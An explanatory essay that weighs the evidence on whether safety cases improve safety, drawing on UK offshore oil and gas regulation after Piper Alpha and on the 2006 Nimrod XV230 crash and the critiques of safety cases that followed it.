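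The timing doesn't fit the 1992 regulations well either. When the economists estimated each year separately, releases stayed within about 8% of the 1995 level until 2004, then fell to 42% below it by 2008. The estimate for 2011 is almost five times the 1995 level, which contradicts the falling counts and probably reflects a fault in that year's data. Between 2004 and 2007, HSE inspected nearly 100 installations to see whether operators were maintaining their safety-critical equipment. The fall fits the timing of this campaign better than the introduction of safety cases, although the inspectors were checking commitments of the kind that safety cases contain.

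Progress after that was uneven. Liability Risk and Insurance's *HSE figures on offshore oil and gas leaks* gives 61 major or significant releases in 2008/09, the lowest since HSE took over, then 85 the next year and 73 the year after. For 2018, HSE's *Hydrocarbon Releases* (2019) lists 112 releases of all kinds. By the time of the report, HSE had classified 49 of them, one as major and 21 as significant. Thirteen of the 112 counted only because of new European reporting rules, so the later figures are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

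More recently, major releases almost disappeared. *Health & Safety Insight 2025* (2025), by the industry's trade association, OEUK, reports that 2024 was the fifth year in a row without one, although injury rates rose that year. HSE's *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2025* (2026) extends the run to a sixth year. HSE's *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report* (2026) records one major release in the first quarter of 2026, which ended the run. HSE does not validate these quarterly figures before publishing them.

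Part of the long decline must come from the industry shrinking, since British oil and gas production peaked in 1999. HSE also warned in *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* (2025) that it was still finding serious failings in how crews isolate equipment, which means making sure that no oil or gas can reach it while somebody works on it. Such failures remain among the main causes of releases, 37 years after a pump with a missing valve led to the destruction of Piper Alpha.

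### Deaths, and other countries

Deaths on British installations have become rare. The trade magazine Oil and Gas Advancement, citing HSE, reported eight in the ten years to 2014/15, in an industry with about 34,000 full-time equivalent workers at the end of that period. HSE's count excludes helicopter accidents, three of which killed 27 people in the same decade. The death in 2014/15 was caused by a fall from height, the kind of accident ordinary safety law covers.

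These counts also allow a rough check of the 1995 predictions. The 13 installations had about 8% of the offshore workforce. If the rest of the industry had been as dangerous, their predicted 1.19 deaths a year after improvements would imply about 15 a year across British waters. The actual number was 3.5 a year, including the helicopter crashes. The 13 installations may have been unusually dangerous, the calculations may have overstated the risk, or the decade may have been lucky, since much of the calculated risk comes from rare disasters. In 2012 gas escaped from a well on the Elgin platform for more than seven weeks. The operator evacuated everyone, and the gas never ignited.

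The American presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster reported that between 2004 and 2009, before the disaster, deaths per hour worked were more than four times as high in American as in European waters, although many of the same companies worked in both. The United States did not require safety cases, but the European figure combines Britain, which did, with Norway, where companies follow goal-setting rules without having to submit a safety case for acceptance. The comparison therefore supports the general North Sea approach over the American one of that time, but it is weak evidence about safety cases in particular. The figures also count deaths from falls and crane accidents together with deaths from explosions.

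Hopkins writes, citing a former Shell auditor, that rigs in British waters have better fire protection than those in the Gulf of Mexico. He attributes this to the British duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable.

Norway's regulator, Havtil, recorded no fatal offshore accidents in 2025. Australia's regulator, NOPSEMA (2026), also recorded none that year and found injury rates near five-year lows. Small workforces often go a year without a death, so one such year is almost no evidence of which system is better.

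Even a good comparison between countries might understate the effect of the British rules. Fifteen of the 16 oil companies in the 1995 survey said that the regulations had benefited their operations abroad, and three of the large ones applied a safety case approach worldwide. If British rules made foreign platforms safer too, the difference in safety between the countries would be smaller than the rules' real effect.

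### Why the cause is so hard to isolate

Suppose that under the old rules Britain could expect one disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha every 20 years. It has now gone 38 years without another. The chance of that would be about 15% if nothing had improved, and about 83% if the industry had become ten times safer. The clean record is therefore between five and six times as likely with the large improvement as with none, which is modest evidence that safety improved. If nothing had improved, the chance of avoiding a disaster would fall to 5% over a 60-year period.

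That calculation cannot show what caused an improvement. Within a few years of Piper Alpha, the industry got not only safety cases but also new shutdown valves, elected safety representatives, a different regulator with far more staff, and new rules on fire and emergency response. Companies also began making changes before the regulations required them to, so the effect has no clear starting date. The regulations covered every installation, which left no platforms without safety cases for comparison.

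New platforms also replaced old ones, operators cut the number of people on board, and more of the equipment ran by remote control. These changes reduce expected deaths and would have happened to some extent even without safety cases. HSE's *An evaluation of current legislative requirements for verification* tried to isolate the effect of one part of the regime, the independent checking introduced in 1996, by comparing it with an imagined world in which the old certificates had continued. That comparison depends on guesses about what companies would have done in that world.

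Given these difficulties, Hopkins concludes that people must fall back on expert opinion, which is largely favourable. Wilkinson leaves the final verdict to "the historians of health and safety" and says regulators have to decide in the meantime. Hopkins also cites Fitzgerald and Breen, who blame the failures of safety cases on implementation rather than on the idea itself. That defence is weak, because a regime that most regulators cannot implement well is a poor one even if the idea is sound. More sceptically, Thompson and Taylor ask whether producing safety cases reduces offshore risk or mainly keeps consultants in well-paid work, but they offer no accident data either, and they accept that writing a case during design makes an installation safer.

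### What can still be inferred

The best evidence concerns physical changes. Companies spent hundreds of millions of pounds on refuges, fire protection and safer living quarters, and attributed the spending to the regulations. These measures address the ways people died on Piper Alpha. At least some of them very likely reduced the danger, though nobody can say by how much. The benefit was probably greatest on old platforms with many people and obvious faults, and smaller on modern ones. The predicted 70% reduction is too uncertain to use as an estimate for the industry.

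It is harder to say how much of the improvement required a safety case. A government could have ordered companies to build refuges, as it ordered them to fit valves in 1989, though it would have had to find one rule to suit very different installations. The railways are a useful comparison because in 2006 they dropped only the detailed safety case. Between February 2007 and August 2020, Britain's main-line railway operated without one, and no passenger died in a collision or derailment. Other things had improved too. For example, by the end of 2003 the railway had finished installing equipment that automatically brakes a train when it passes a red signal.

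## Which features made the regimes work?

The accident record cannot show which parts of a safety case regime matter most, so the usual answers come from people who ran these regimes or studied them closely. Hopkins drew up a list of five features for American regulators, and found that explaining the system to outsiders revealed things the British and Australians take for granted. Wilkinson had made a similar list ten years earlier, based on British practice.

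| Hopkins | Closest items in Wilkinson's list |
|---|---|
| A hazard-management framework | The case identifies the safety-critical equipment and management, and sets performance standards for them |
| A duty to make the case to the regulator | The operator itself produces the case |
| A competent, independent and well-resourced regulator | A competent and independent regulator that can prohibit the activity |
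| Workforce involvement | Workforce involvement |
| A general duty of care | None |

Wilkinson probably left out the general duty because every British regime already rested on the 1974 Act, though he says the main requirement in all of them is to reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable. He asks only for a regulator that can prohibit the activity, whereas Hopkins wants one that formally accepts or rejects the case. Wilkinson's wording had to cover Britain's chemical sites, where the regulator never formally accepts the report. Hopkins says his five features depend on each other and a working regime needs all of them.

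### Finding the hazards and defending the choices

A hazard-management framework requires a company to look for major hazards everywhere on its installation, including places that have never had problems, and to plan how to control each one. At Longford, the gas plant that exploded was the only one of the three that Esso had not studied this way, but it was also the oldest and may have been the most dangerous anyway.

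Companies can also do this work badly. Hopkins notes that American refineries have to analyse their hazards in much the same way as British ones, but no regulator judges the result before they start operating. Under a safety case regime, the company has to show the regulator how it looked for hazards and assessed the risks, and why it chose one control over another. If it chose hand-held extinguishers for a pump room, for example, it must have considered a water spray and have a reason for rejecting it.

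Wilkinson insists that the operator must do this work, because a regulator cannot always be on board and will never know the plant as well. North Sea experience supports him. By 1995, according to HSE's interim evaluation, many companies were relying less on contractors for their quantitative risk assessments. In-house specialists were more likely to understand how the results applied to the company, and were still there to answer questions later. One manager said that the regulations "forced us to go back to first principles". This evidence comes from companies that had just spent a great deal on safety cases, and there was no comparison group of companies that only had to file their studies.

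### How the regulator can reject a weak standard

Suppose the owner of a drilling rig proposes fire protection that meets an old industry standard, while other companies now fit something better. An inspector enforcing purely prescriptive rules could object only if a rule required the better version. Under a general duty, the inspector can say that the better version is evidently practicable, and that the owner must adopt it or show that the cost would be grossly disproportionate. Hopkins thinks this in effect obliges operators to follow the best international standards. That slightly overstates the duty, since a company can still reject the best standard if it shows that the standard fails the cost test.

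HSE raised an objection of this kind about two drilling rigs in the early 1990s. On both rigs, the equipment for removing gas from the drilling fluid fell short of British standards. One owner installed a new unit and the other modified the old one.

The wording of the duty matters because major hazard sites rely on several layers of protection. If a company does not fit an automatic cut-out, a disaster becomes more likely but is still very unlikely, since the other layers remain. The American duty covers only hazards likely to cause serious harm, so it does not easily apply to the missing cut-out. A duty to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable does apply, as long as fitting cut-outs is normal good practice.

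The same flexibility can lower standards. Whyte's (1999) doctoral thesis on the North Sea, *Power, Ideology and the Regulation of Safety*, gives the example of standby vessels, which wait near platforms to rescue people from the sea. New regulations in 1995 replaced a defined minimum level of cover with a test of reasonable practicability, and HSE immediately received three or four applications to reduce the number of boats. The companies said newer boats could cope better with an emergency. Workers wanted a boat close by and complained that nobody had properly consulted them.

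The general duty gives the regulator grounds to object, and because the regulator must accept the safety case before operations begin, it can object while the company is still waiting for permission. Its position is weaker once a platform is running. Australia's offshore regulator, NOPSA, told Bills and Agostini that it could prohibit an activity only if the danger was immediate, and that it struggled to prove a breach when a company had followed part of its safety case. It also believed it needed a history of formal notices before it could prosecute, and the limits on issuing notices made that history hard to build.

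In Britain, the November 1995 deadline for acceptance gave HSE some of this leverage even over platforms already running. After HSE questioned the upper limit of risk used for one oil and gas platform, the operator brought forward its safety upgrades, including fire protection for the platform's structure, by up to a year.

Acceptance also exposes the regulator to criticism. Wilkinson points out that the public sees an accepted case and few prosecutions, and may conclude that the regulator is soft, because the arguments that led to improvements happened in private. After a disaster, people may blame the regulator for accepting the case. Wilkinson thinks this would be fair only if the accepted controls could never have worked. In his experience, accidents usually happen because operators fail to meet the standards they set themselves.

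### What a competent regulator costs

A safety case may be worthless unless a competent outsider examines it, as was the one for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft, which the service approved internally before a fatal crash in 2006. Hopkins writes that many governments have nevertheless assumed that passing the law was enough. Wilkinson, like HSE, thinks that operators prepare their cases more carefully when they expect an expert to read them, and that a regulator will seldom need its legal powers if operators believe it would use them.

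Regulators need an unusual mix of staff. NOPSA aimed to have at least two people in each technical speciality it needed, and hired consultants to fill the gaps. It looked for people who had experience in a major hazard industry, preferably offshore, and who could manage and persuade. Bills and Agostini still found that too few of its staff had worked in drilling or production. NOPSA also lacked specialists in how human error and company organisation contribute to accidents, while HSE had a team for this.

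When Australia planned NOPSA, it expected the regulator to need at least 24 inspectors. The number of facilities paying NOPSA's levy rose from 44 to 101 between 2005 and 2008, but by early 2009 it had only 28 inspectors. Increasing the planned 24 in proportion to the number of facilities would have given 55, though the long-term staffed production facilities, which presumably needed much of the attention, had increased only from 32 to 37. Bills and Agostini thought 40 inspectors more realistic for the existing work, and up to 50 to allow for extra duties.

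Around 2009, Norway's regulator had about 160 staff for 104 installations and onshore plants. HSE's offshore division had about the same number for some 250 installations, and NOPSA had about 55 for its 101 facilities. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the Norwegian staff also dealt with the environment and HSE's could call on lawyers and laboratories elsewhere in an agency of more than 3,000 people.

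More staff do not automatically mean fewer accidents. HSE's offshore division grew to more than 300 people in the 1990s and then shrank to about 160, yet there were far fewer leaks in 2008 than in 1995. By then it had finished the first round of assessments, so it had less to do. The evidence that a regulator's competence matters comes mainly from places that lacked it, such as New Zealand, which had two mines inspectors before the Pike River explosion, and Australia, when six understaffed authorities shared the work. This evidence is skewed, because governments seldom hold inquiries into weak regulators whose industries have been lucky, but it is still better than the evidence for most of the other features.

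The industry usually pays for its own regulator. Australia charges offshore companies a levy, and HSE bills them by the hour. At HSE's current offshore rate of £332 an hour, 500 hours of an inspector's time would cost a company £166,000, which is small beside the millions that some improvements cost. These charges can help a regulator grow with the industry and compete with it for engineers. Companies must pay by law, so they cannot withhold money over a decision they dislike, which helps protect the regulator's independence. Under hourly billing, a company pays more if its case is muddled and takes longer to assess, but it also pays for every extra question and may resent a thorough inspector.

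A regulator can also lose its independence through political pressure. Barrell explains that Cullen wanted HSE to have a separate division only for offshore safety, with its own specialist inspectors. Cullen also wanted the regulator to set a minimum time that every refuge must withstand a fire. According to Whyte, the operators' association, UKOOA, objected, and in 1992 HSE conceded that some small installations with few people might manage with less than the proposed hour. Whyte sees this as the industry overturning one of Cullen's clearest recommendations, though the concession may have been sensible, since a small crew can get away faster.

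Woolfson's *Safety on North Sea oil platforms is being hampered by free market philosophy* describes an inspection of Piper Bravo, the platform that replaced Piper Alpha. Inspectors found a long list of management failures, some almost a year old, and asked the owners to reply in writing within 28 days. Woolfson blames the government's drive for deregulation, including new appeal procedures that made regulators think very hard before enforcing the law.

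### What the law gave offshore workers

Workers know things about an installation that the inspectors and the company's engineers do not, and they are on board far more often than an inspector. On Piper Alpha, the people who used the work permits could see that signatures and gas tests were missing, while senior managers believed all was well. Wilkinson adds that people who see how their task fits into the safety case are more likely to do it properly, because they know why it matters.

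In 1980, the Burgoyne committee recommended a safety committee on every installation. According to Whyte, talks on the subject led to three meetings and no result over the next eight years. The Independent's *Five years later they are still in peril on the sea*, an article by a Glasgow University professor, says that the voluntary committees of that period either did not exist or followed an agenda set by management. Three days after Piper Alpha, the Department of Energy announced that it would make a system of representatives and committees compulsory.

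The *Offshore Installations (Safety Representatives and Safety Committees) Regulations 1989* came into force in September 1989. Workers elect representatives from constituencies of up to 40 people, and the representatives can contact HSE directly, according to *The SI971 Elected Safety Representative*, a guide from the industry body Step Change in Safety. A candidate who stands unopposed counts as elected. The regulations let representatives inspect any part of the installation, seek advice from outside it, and take paid time off for their duties and training.

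Onshore, trade unions could appoint safety representatives under regulations from 1977. UKOOA opposed extending this right offshore, and the government did not extend it. Cullen later accepted that union appointments could help, mainly because a union's backing would give representatives credibility and help them resist pressure. He did not recommend giving unions a formal role, but he did recommend that the law protect representatives from victimisation and that operators pay for their training.

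The 1992 safety case regulations required operators to consult safety representatives when preparing a case. In 2005 the government extended this duty to reviews and revisions, and required each case to summarise the consultation, according to HSE's guidance for inspectors, *Duty holder consultation with safety representatives in safety cases*. A summary can show that a meeting took place even if the company changed nothing as a result.

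### What workers said in 1995

In February and March 1995, Aberdeen University researchers gave questionnaires to workers on their way to the platforms, and 1,102 returned them. Asked how they felt about the requirement for an accepted safety case, 72% said they were more confident that companies were managing or reducing the risks. Most of the others felt no different, and only eight felt less confident.

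The confidence may have rested partly on a misunderstanding, since people may well feel safer if they believe that the regulator, rather than their employer, designed the precautions. More than 90% recognised a correct definition of a safety case, but almost a quarter thought it was a set of HSE instructions to the company, and more than a fifth thought HSE was responsible for producing it.

Of the respondents, 113 were current or former safety representatives, and 19% of the representatives seemed unaware that management had to consult them on the safety case. Other workers were more likely to know this. The comparison is shaky because 19% is only about 21 people if all 113 answered, and at least 38 of the representatives had finished serving before the safety case regulations took effect in 1993. But about a third of representatives also felt poorly informed about the safety case, and few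 regularly used their rights beyond reading it.

*Offshore Safety Management in the "New Era"* (Whyte, Tombs and Smith, 1995) gives a much less favourable account. It draws on interviews with 34 offshore workers at about the same time, mostly in pubs and some in a trade union club in Aberdeen. Only three had helped prepare a safety case. On one platform, a company executive held an hour's meeting in the cinema and spent half of it explaining how the company prepared a safety case. The executive then invited comments on a document that nobody in the audience had seen, but received none. At another meeting, most of the workers wanted the lifeboats moved, but managers told them it was too late because the case was already awaiting approval.

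The interviewees did report one success. A group of drillers asked their representative to tell the installation manager that they could not work safely after two weeks on board, and the manager exempted them from a new three-week shift.

### Losing work for raising a concern

All the workers Whyte and colleagues interviewed agreed that representatives could not raise certain subjects for fear of reprisal, especially problems that might interrupt production. One representative objected when a crew lifted heavy equipment with winches designed to carry people. The manager told him to "stick it or quit". When he got back to Aberdeen soon afterwards, he learned that he was "not required back".

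Workers shorten this phrase to NRB. Contractors employ most offshore workers, so an operator can get rid of someone by telling the contractor not to send that person again, without dismissing anyone itself. One interviewee pointed out that the protection Cullen proposed for representatives would help only after the event.

Whyte and colleagues do not claim that their sample was representative, and they openly favour a larger role for unions. But an official 1993 report to HSE by Spaven and others at Aberdeen University, quoted in Whyte's thesis, found much the same fear. In that study, 47.7% of safety representatives feared victimisation and 55.8% believed that managers victimised representatives. About one in six had avoided raising an issue because of this fear. The Aberdeen team recommended better guidance, which HSE published in 1998, but Whyte thought the problem needed a change in the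 law.

Similar complaints had already reached Parliament by March 1991, when the MP Robert Hughes reminded a minister of reports that people had suddenly lost their jobs after being elected to safety committees (Hansard, *Offshore Installations*).

In their history of the industry's labour disputes, the academics Woolfson, Foster and Beck treat safety and union rights as parts of the same struggle. In a separate chapter, Woolfson and colleagues describe the companies' response to the Cullen Report as latent resistance, and doubt that safety improved as much as the industry claimed. Some offshore workers had formed their own union, the Offshore Industry Liaison Committee, because they thought the established unions had neglected safety. Woolfson and Beck write in *Union recognition in Britain's offshore oil and gas industry* that employers responded to a 1999 law on union recognition by making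 agreements with the established unions in order to exclude the Committee.

The fear has lasted. An HSE official quoted in Energy Voice's *New guidelines to give North Sea safety reps purpose and direction* said four representatives had complained of discrimination that year. The number is small, but frightened workers are unlikely to complain. Upstream's *Offshore safety struggle is still not over 30 years after Piper Alpha* reports that industry and union officials thought the system of representatives was failing workers. Participants in workshops described by the campaign group Platform (2023) said companies still refused to take back workers who raised concerns.

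These accounts are good evidence of fear, but they do not measure its effect on accidents. To measure that, researchers would need to compare leaks on installations where representatives speak freely with leaks on those where they do not. Without such a comparison, the case for workforce involvement rests on expert judgement and on disasters in which managers missed what workers knew.

### Does a regime need all five features?

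Hopkins's claim that a regime needs all five features is stronger than the evidence for it. Norway does not require formal acceptance of a safety case, and its record is not obviously worse than Britain's. But its regulator screens companies before they may operate, and around 2009 it had more than twice as many staff per installation as HSE. Britain's chemical sites have never needed formal acceptance, and its main-line railway gave up the detailed safety case in 2006. If Whyte and Woolfson are right about victimisation, Britain's offshore regime lacked effective workforce involvement for years, yet the danger to workers very probably fell.

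All these systems kept a specialist regulator with the power to stop an operation. The importance of the general duty is harder to test, because Britain, Australia and New Zealand all have one. Hopkins's comparison of fire protection on British and American rigs relies on a single former Shell auditor. New Zealand had had a general duty for 18 years when the Pike River mine exploded, so the duty is not enough on its own.

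## How do safety cases fail?

In 2006 the Royal Air Force lost Nimrod XV230, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft, and 14 people to a fire that the aircraft's safety case, finished the year before, should have anticipated. On 2 September the Nimrod refuelled in mid-air over Helmand, Afghanistan. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, recounts that within 90 seconds of finishing, the crew had a fire warning from the bomb bay and a smoke warning from further back. They turned for Kandahar but could not reach the fire in the lower fuselage, which had no automatic extinguishing system. A Harrier pilot saw the Nimrod explode six minutes after the first warning.

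Charles Haddon-Cave, then a senior barrister, investigated the loss for the defence secretary for two years and published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded that fuel had ignited on a pipe carrying very hot air through a compartment beside a fuel tank. The manufacturers had fitted the pipe in about 1969, extended it to supply extra air conditioning in about 1979, and added permanent equipment for mid-air refuelling in about 1989. The fuel most likely overflowed through a valve during refuelling, ran back along the outside of the fuselage and seeped into the compartment. A leaking fuel coupling was the next most likely source.

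The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* points out that if the fuel came from the overflow valve, every component may have worked as its designers intended, although Haddon-Cave has called the accident a "pure technical failure". The danger came from a combination of design decisions made over 20 years, and someone had to look at the whole aircraft to see it.

### How the Nimrod case was written and approved

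Regulations introduced in September 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft. BAE Systems, successor to the Nimrod's manufacturers, carried out the first two phases of the aircraft's safety case, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to *Normalisation of Deviance*, Pennington's review of Haddon-Cave's report.

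The case contained basic errors about the compartment where the fire started:

| What the safety case stated | What was true of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| The compartment had fire detection and suppression | It had neither |
| Crews used the hot-air pipe only when starting the engines | They routinely used it throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the pipe's surface cooler than the air inside it | The insulation had gaps and was in poor condition in places |
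| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | The fleet had about 30 such leaks in 1988, and operational aircraft had one a fortnight by 2006 |

The people who flew and repaired Nimrods could have corrected most of these errors. But few people at RAF Kinloss, where the aircraft were based, knew the safety case existed. Its full contents were accessible only from one computer terminal at a BAE Systems site.

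The safety case listed the hot pipe as hazard H73, but nobody assessed it properly. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was both. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished and deliberately concealed how much work remained. QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of the reports. The ministry's team, which had put a relatively junior person in charge of the project, did not check them either. It then dealt with the open hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's leader later said that it had graded an explosion in the compartment as "improbable", and that a higher grade would have required further action.

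Haddon-Cave traced these failures to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the aircraft had no permanent refuelling equipment for much of the period and the RAF began to use the fleet much more heavily only in the late 1990s. A rupture of the hot-air pipe on another Nimrod in November 2004 should also have cast doubt on the assumption.

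Nobody outside the project had to be convinced by the safety case. The ministry's team approved it at a meeting that, according to Hopkins, the team called a "customer acceptance conference", and the independent adviser was working for the same team. Meanwhile, the ministry's logistics organisation was trying to cut its costs by 20% in five years, and Haddon-Cave believed this had distracted it from airworthiness.

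### What Haddon-Cave recommended

Haddon-Cave found a system that produced documents asserting safety without reducing the danger, which he called "paper safety". He thought the problem extended well beyond the Nimrod. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) repeats his list of a dozen common faults in military safety cases. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote long documents, partly to justify their invoices. They gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and described an old aircraft as designed, without considering how it had aged.

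He still called safety cases "invaluable" and wanted the ministry to keep them. He proposed renaming them "Risk Cases", because authors asked to manage risks might be less inclined to assume safety. He wanted them to be short and easy to understand, and he wanted the people who flew and maintained the aircraft to have a major role in writing them. He also wanted the regulator to own each Risk Case, which was an odd choice because a regulator that owns a case is badly placed to challenge it.

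The government accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations. In December 2009 the defence secretary, Bob Ainsworth, told MPs about plans for a military aviation authority, changes to how airworthiness is managed, and a different relationship with industry (UK Parliament, *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*, 2009). The new Military Aviation Authority regulates every aircraft on the military register. Those accountable for the risk to life must use a safety case to show how they manage it, so the authority can examine a case that someone else is responsible for. The authority is separate from the squadrons and project teams, but its powers come from the defence secretary.

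The new name didn't last, and the authority's manual still calls the document a safety case, defined in almost the words that Haddon-Cave wanted to replace. Some of the old faults also survived. The authority reports that its audits found the development of safety cases "poorly defined and, consequently, poorly understood", especially when new aircraft were entering service. Too often, a case collected evidence without an argument to connect it. After a research report in October 2016 recommended clearer requirements, the authority revised its rules and guidance. A dedicated regulator was therefore not enough to prevent weak cases, although its audits found them.

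### Does asking for proof of safety invite bias?

Nancy Leveson, a professor of engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), advised the American commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster, heard many people recommend safety cases, and set out her objections in a working paper (Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*). She thinks the trouble starts with asking people to argue that a system is safe. They look for evidence that it is and tend to discount the rest, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Leveson believes this bias affects the people who review safety cases as well as those who write them.

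She wants engineers to look for ways the system could be unsafe. Her method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), starts from a map of who or what controls each part of the system. The engineers then ask how each control action could cause harm if it came too late, went on too long or did not come at all. For the Nimrod, they might have asked what would happen if the tanker kept pumping when a tank was full. The answer would have led them to the overflow valve, and perhaps from there to the hot pipe.

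But searching for hazards does not remove the bias by itself. The Nimrod safety case listed the hot pipe as a numbered hazard. The ministry's team then graded that hazard on the assumption that the aircraft was safe, and the team could have done the same with a hazard from an STPA study. Offshore operators also have to search for hazards before they can argue that they control them, so Leveson's alternative is closer to a good safety case than the dispute suggests.

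The usual reply to Leveson is that someone else must challenge the argument. Peter Wilkinson, the former regulator, accepts her point about bias and says this bias is why Britain and Australia put so much weight on rigorous challenge by the regulator (Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*). He thinks she relies too heavily on Nimrod. He adds that detailed rules also rest on the unproved claim that anyone who follows them will be safe.

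Leveson doubts that regulators can provide the challenge. In *NYTimes*, a 2014 email discussion among safety engineers, she described meeting a European regulator who depended on quantitative risk assessment because the systems he regulated had become too complex to understand. She asked how he could tell whether the calculations were right, and he had no answer. This objection is serious for any industry whose technology is new or secret, but weaker for oil platforms, where the regulator can hire people who have designed and run them.

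The two also disagree about which industries to learn from. Leveson points to civil aviation and the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which have excellent records and, she says, do not use safety cases. Wilkinson replies that detailed rules can cover all the submarines because one organisation runs them and has only a few classes, whereas oil platforms differ widely and belong to many companies. Civil aviation is a less clear example than Leveson suggests. The Military Aviation Authority says that airlines, maintenance organisations and manufacturers each make a separate safety argument for their own part of the work. It thinks this is possible because airliners fly in stable, well-understood conditions.

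### Writing the doubts into the case

Some engineers would build challenges to the safety argument into the safety case itself. Squair (2014), in *NYTimes*, would trust safety cases more if people with no stake in the project reviewed them mercilessly, and more still if the authors had to argue that the system was unsafe. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, goes further than most critics, citing research that a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce. If so, authors need a way to expose their bias because they can't expect to eliminate it.

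One approach is to attach counter-arguments, sometimes called defeaters, to each claim. A sceptic could have written "unless the insulation has gaps" beside the claim that insulation kept the Nimrod's pipe cool. The writers would then have had to inspect some aircraft or leave the doubt visible to anyone who read the case. This works only if the sceptic knows enough to think of the objection and is allowed to write it down.

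Many authors draw the argument as a diagram, often in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The main claim, such as "the aircraft is acceptably safe", goes at the top. Lines connect it to the smaller claims that support it, and each branch ends in a piece of evidence. The diagram can hide a missing step, although it should make one easier to see. Tim Kelly of the University of York, who did much to develop the notation, warned in 2008 that a box stating that the company has dealt with all identified hazards may only point to a list of hazards, where the real position is much less tidy. He also warned that complex coloured diagrams dazzle people, and Haddon-Cave has seen some that were yards long.

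Experiments could show whether the notation improves a reviewer's judgement. A contributor to the 2014 discussion proposed several, including one to test whether an explicit argument helps or hinders a reviewer looking for weaknesses, and another to test whether telling reviewers beforehand that a system is probably safe makes them miss more weaknesses. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), Richard Hawkins of York emphasises the process of developing the case more than the notation. He says this process should include studying why the system may be unsafe.

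Authors can also state how confident they are in each claim. If an argument needs six independent claims to be true and its authors are 95% sure of each, they should be only about 74% sure of the conclusion, which may surprise someone who has approved the claims one at a time. But the people who wrote the argument usually make these estimates themselves. A team that believed the Nimrod was safe anyway would probably have entered high figures.

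### Safety work that cannot bring bad news

Drew Rae, a safety scientist at Griffith University in Australia, asks whether a safety activity could ever change anyone's mind. In *Probative Blindness*, Rae and Alexander start from the idea that preventing an accident depends on people coming to believe, in time, that a situation they thought was safe is unsafe. They use the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that give people confidence but cannot change their minds in this way.

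A favourable safety case is weak evidence of safety if most unsafe systems would get one too. Suppose a commander thinks there is an 80% chance that an aircraft is safe enough, and that 95% of safe aircraft would get a favourable case. If 90% of unsafe aircraft would also get one, a favourable case should raise the commander's estimate only to 81%. If only 20% of them would, the estimate should rise to 95%. The safety case might look identical in both situations, so the commander needs to know how often the process finds something wrong.

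HSE had refused no offshore cases by its 1995 deadline, which looks bad by that standard, but its questions led some operators to change their platforms. The better measure is how often writing or reviewing a case leads to a discovery that someone acts on.

Rae makes a related distinction between the safety of work, which depends on things like tools and surroundings, and "safety work", which people do in the name of safety. In *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?* (Provan and Rae, 2020), a talk to Australian inspectors, Rae put safety cases in the second group, along with risk assessments and inductions. They may help, but only indirectly, and organisations also produce them to satisfy outsiders. His colleague David Provan had come across a 26-page method statement for spraying weeds with a non-toxic product from a hardware shop.

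The argument is strongest for routine jobs like that, where an inspector could learn more by watching the work. Nobody can watch for a disaster that might happen once in a thousand years, so regulators of major hazards have to rely partly on analysis. A safety case can also affect the work directly if the operator writes it early enough to change the design.

### Too long to use and too old to trust

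British offshore safety cases now run to 800 or 1,000 pages, according to Thompson and Taylor. The description of the management system alone can take up more than 100 pages. The case must contain everything the regulator needs to judge it, and HSE's specialists work from nearly 20 templates and guides, each requiring detail in its own field. Operators also have to include information on lavatories, windows and rest rooms, and the resulting document is of little use to the people on the platform.

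Thompson and Taylor suggest a "Light" version for the workforce, or a shorter case that refers specialists to the company's databases. Haddon-Cave recalls that Cullen's report on the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had similarly said that a safety case need only identify the methods used and where to find the details. But a summary can come to differ from the full case, or leave out the specific commitments that inspectors enforce.

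Even a short case goes out of date as equipment ages and crews change how they work. The usual advice is to treat it as a "living document", though a speaker on The Safety of Work, Rae and Provan's podcast, called the phrase a way of getting around the fact that the case is a document. To keep a case current, someone has to compare its assumptions with what happens in operation. Each fuel leak on a Nimrod was evidence against the figure of one in a million flying hours. If the team had committed to reopening hazard H73 after a set number of leaks, it would have had to do so long before the crash.

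### Can poor implementation explain every failure?

Fitzgerald and Breen defend safety cases by arguing that the faults lie in implementation, and Nimrod fits that defence very well. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. Nimrod's safety case had no external regulator and almost no contribution from the workforce, so it lacked two of the five features that Hopkins considers essential.

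Defenders of safety cases can blame misuse after every failure, but a contributor to *Measurement + Control*, an email discussion from 2013, remarked that the protest "that's not proper use" gets weaker each time someone misuses one. Many of the complaints about Nimrod were not new in 2009. Witnesses at the Ladbroke Grove inquiry had already described railway safety cases that outside consultants wrote to satisfy the regulations, and auditors who followed paper trails without asking whether the case was adequate.

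To make the defence testable, its supporters would have to say in advance what good implementation requires. Hopkins's list of five features would do. A safety case that had all five and still missed a hazard that competent engineers should have found would then be evidence against the defence. Nimrod is not such a case. The railway cases from before Ladbroke Grove don't qualify either, because the train operators' cases were accepted by Railtrack, which had its own commercial interests. But if the conditions are so demanding that hardly any regime meets them, the defence remains unrefuted only because nobody can test it.

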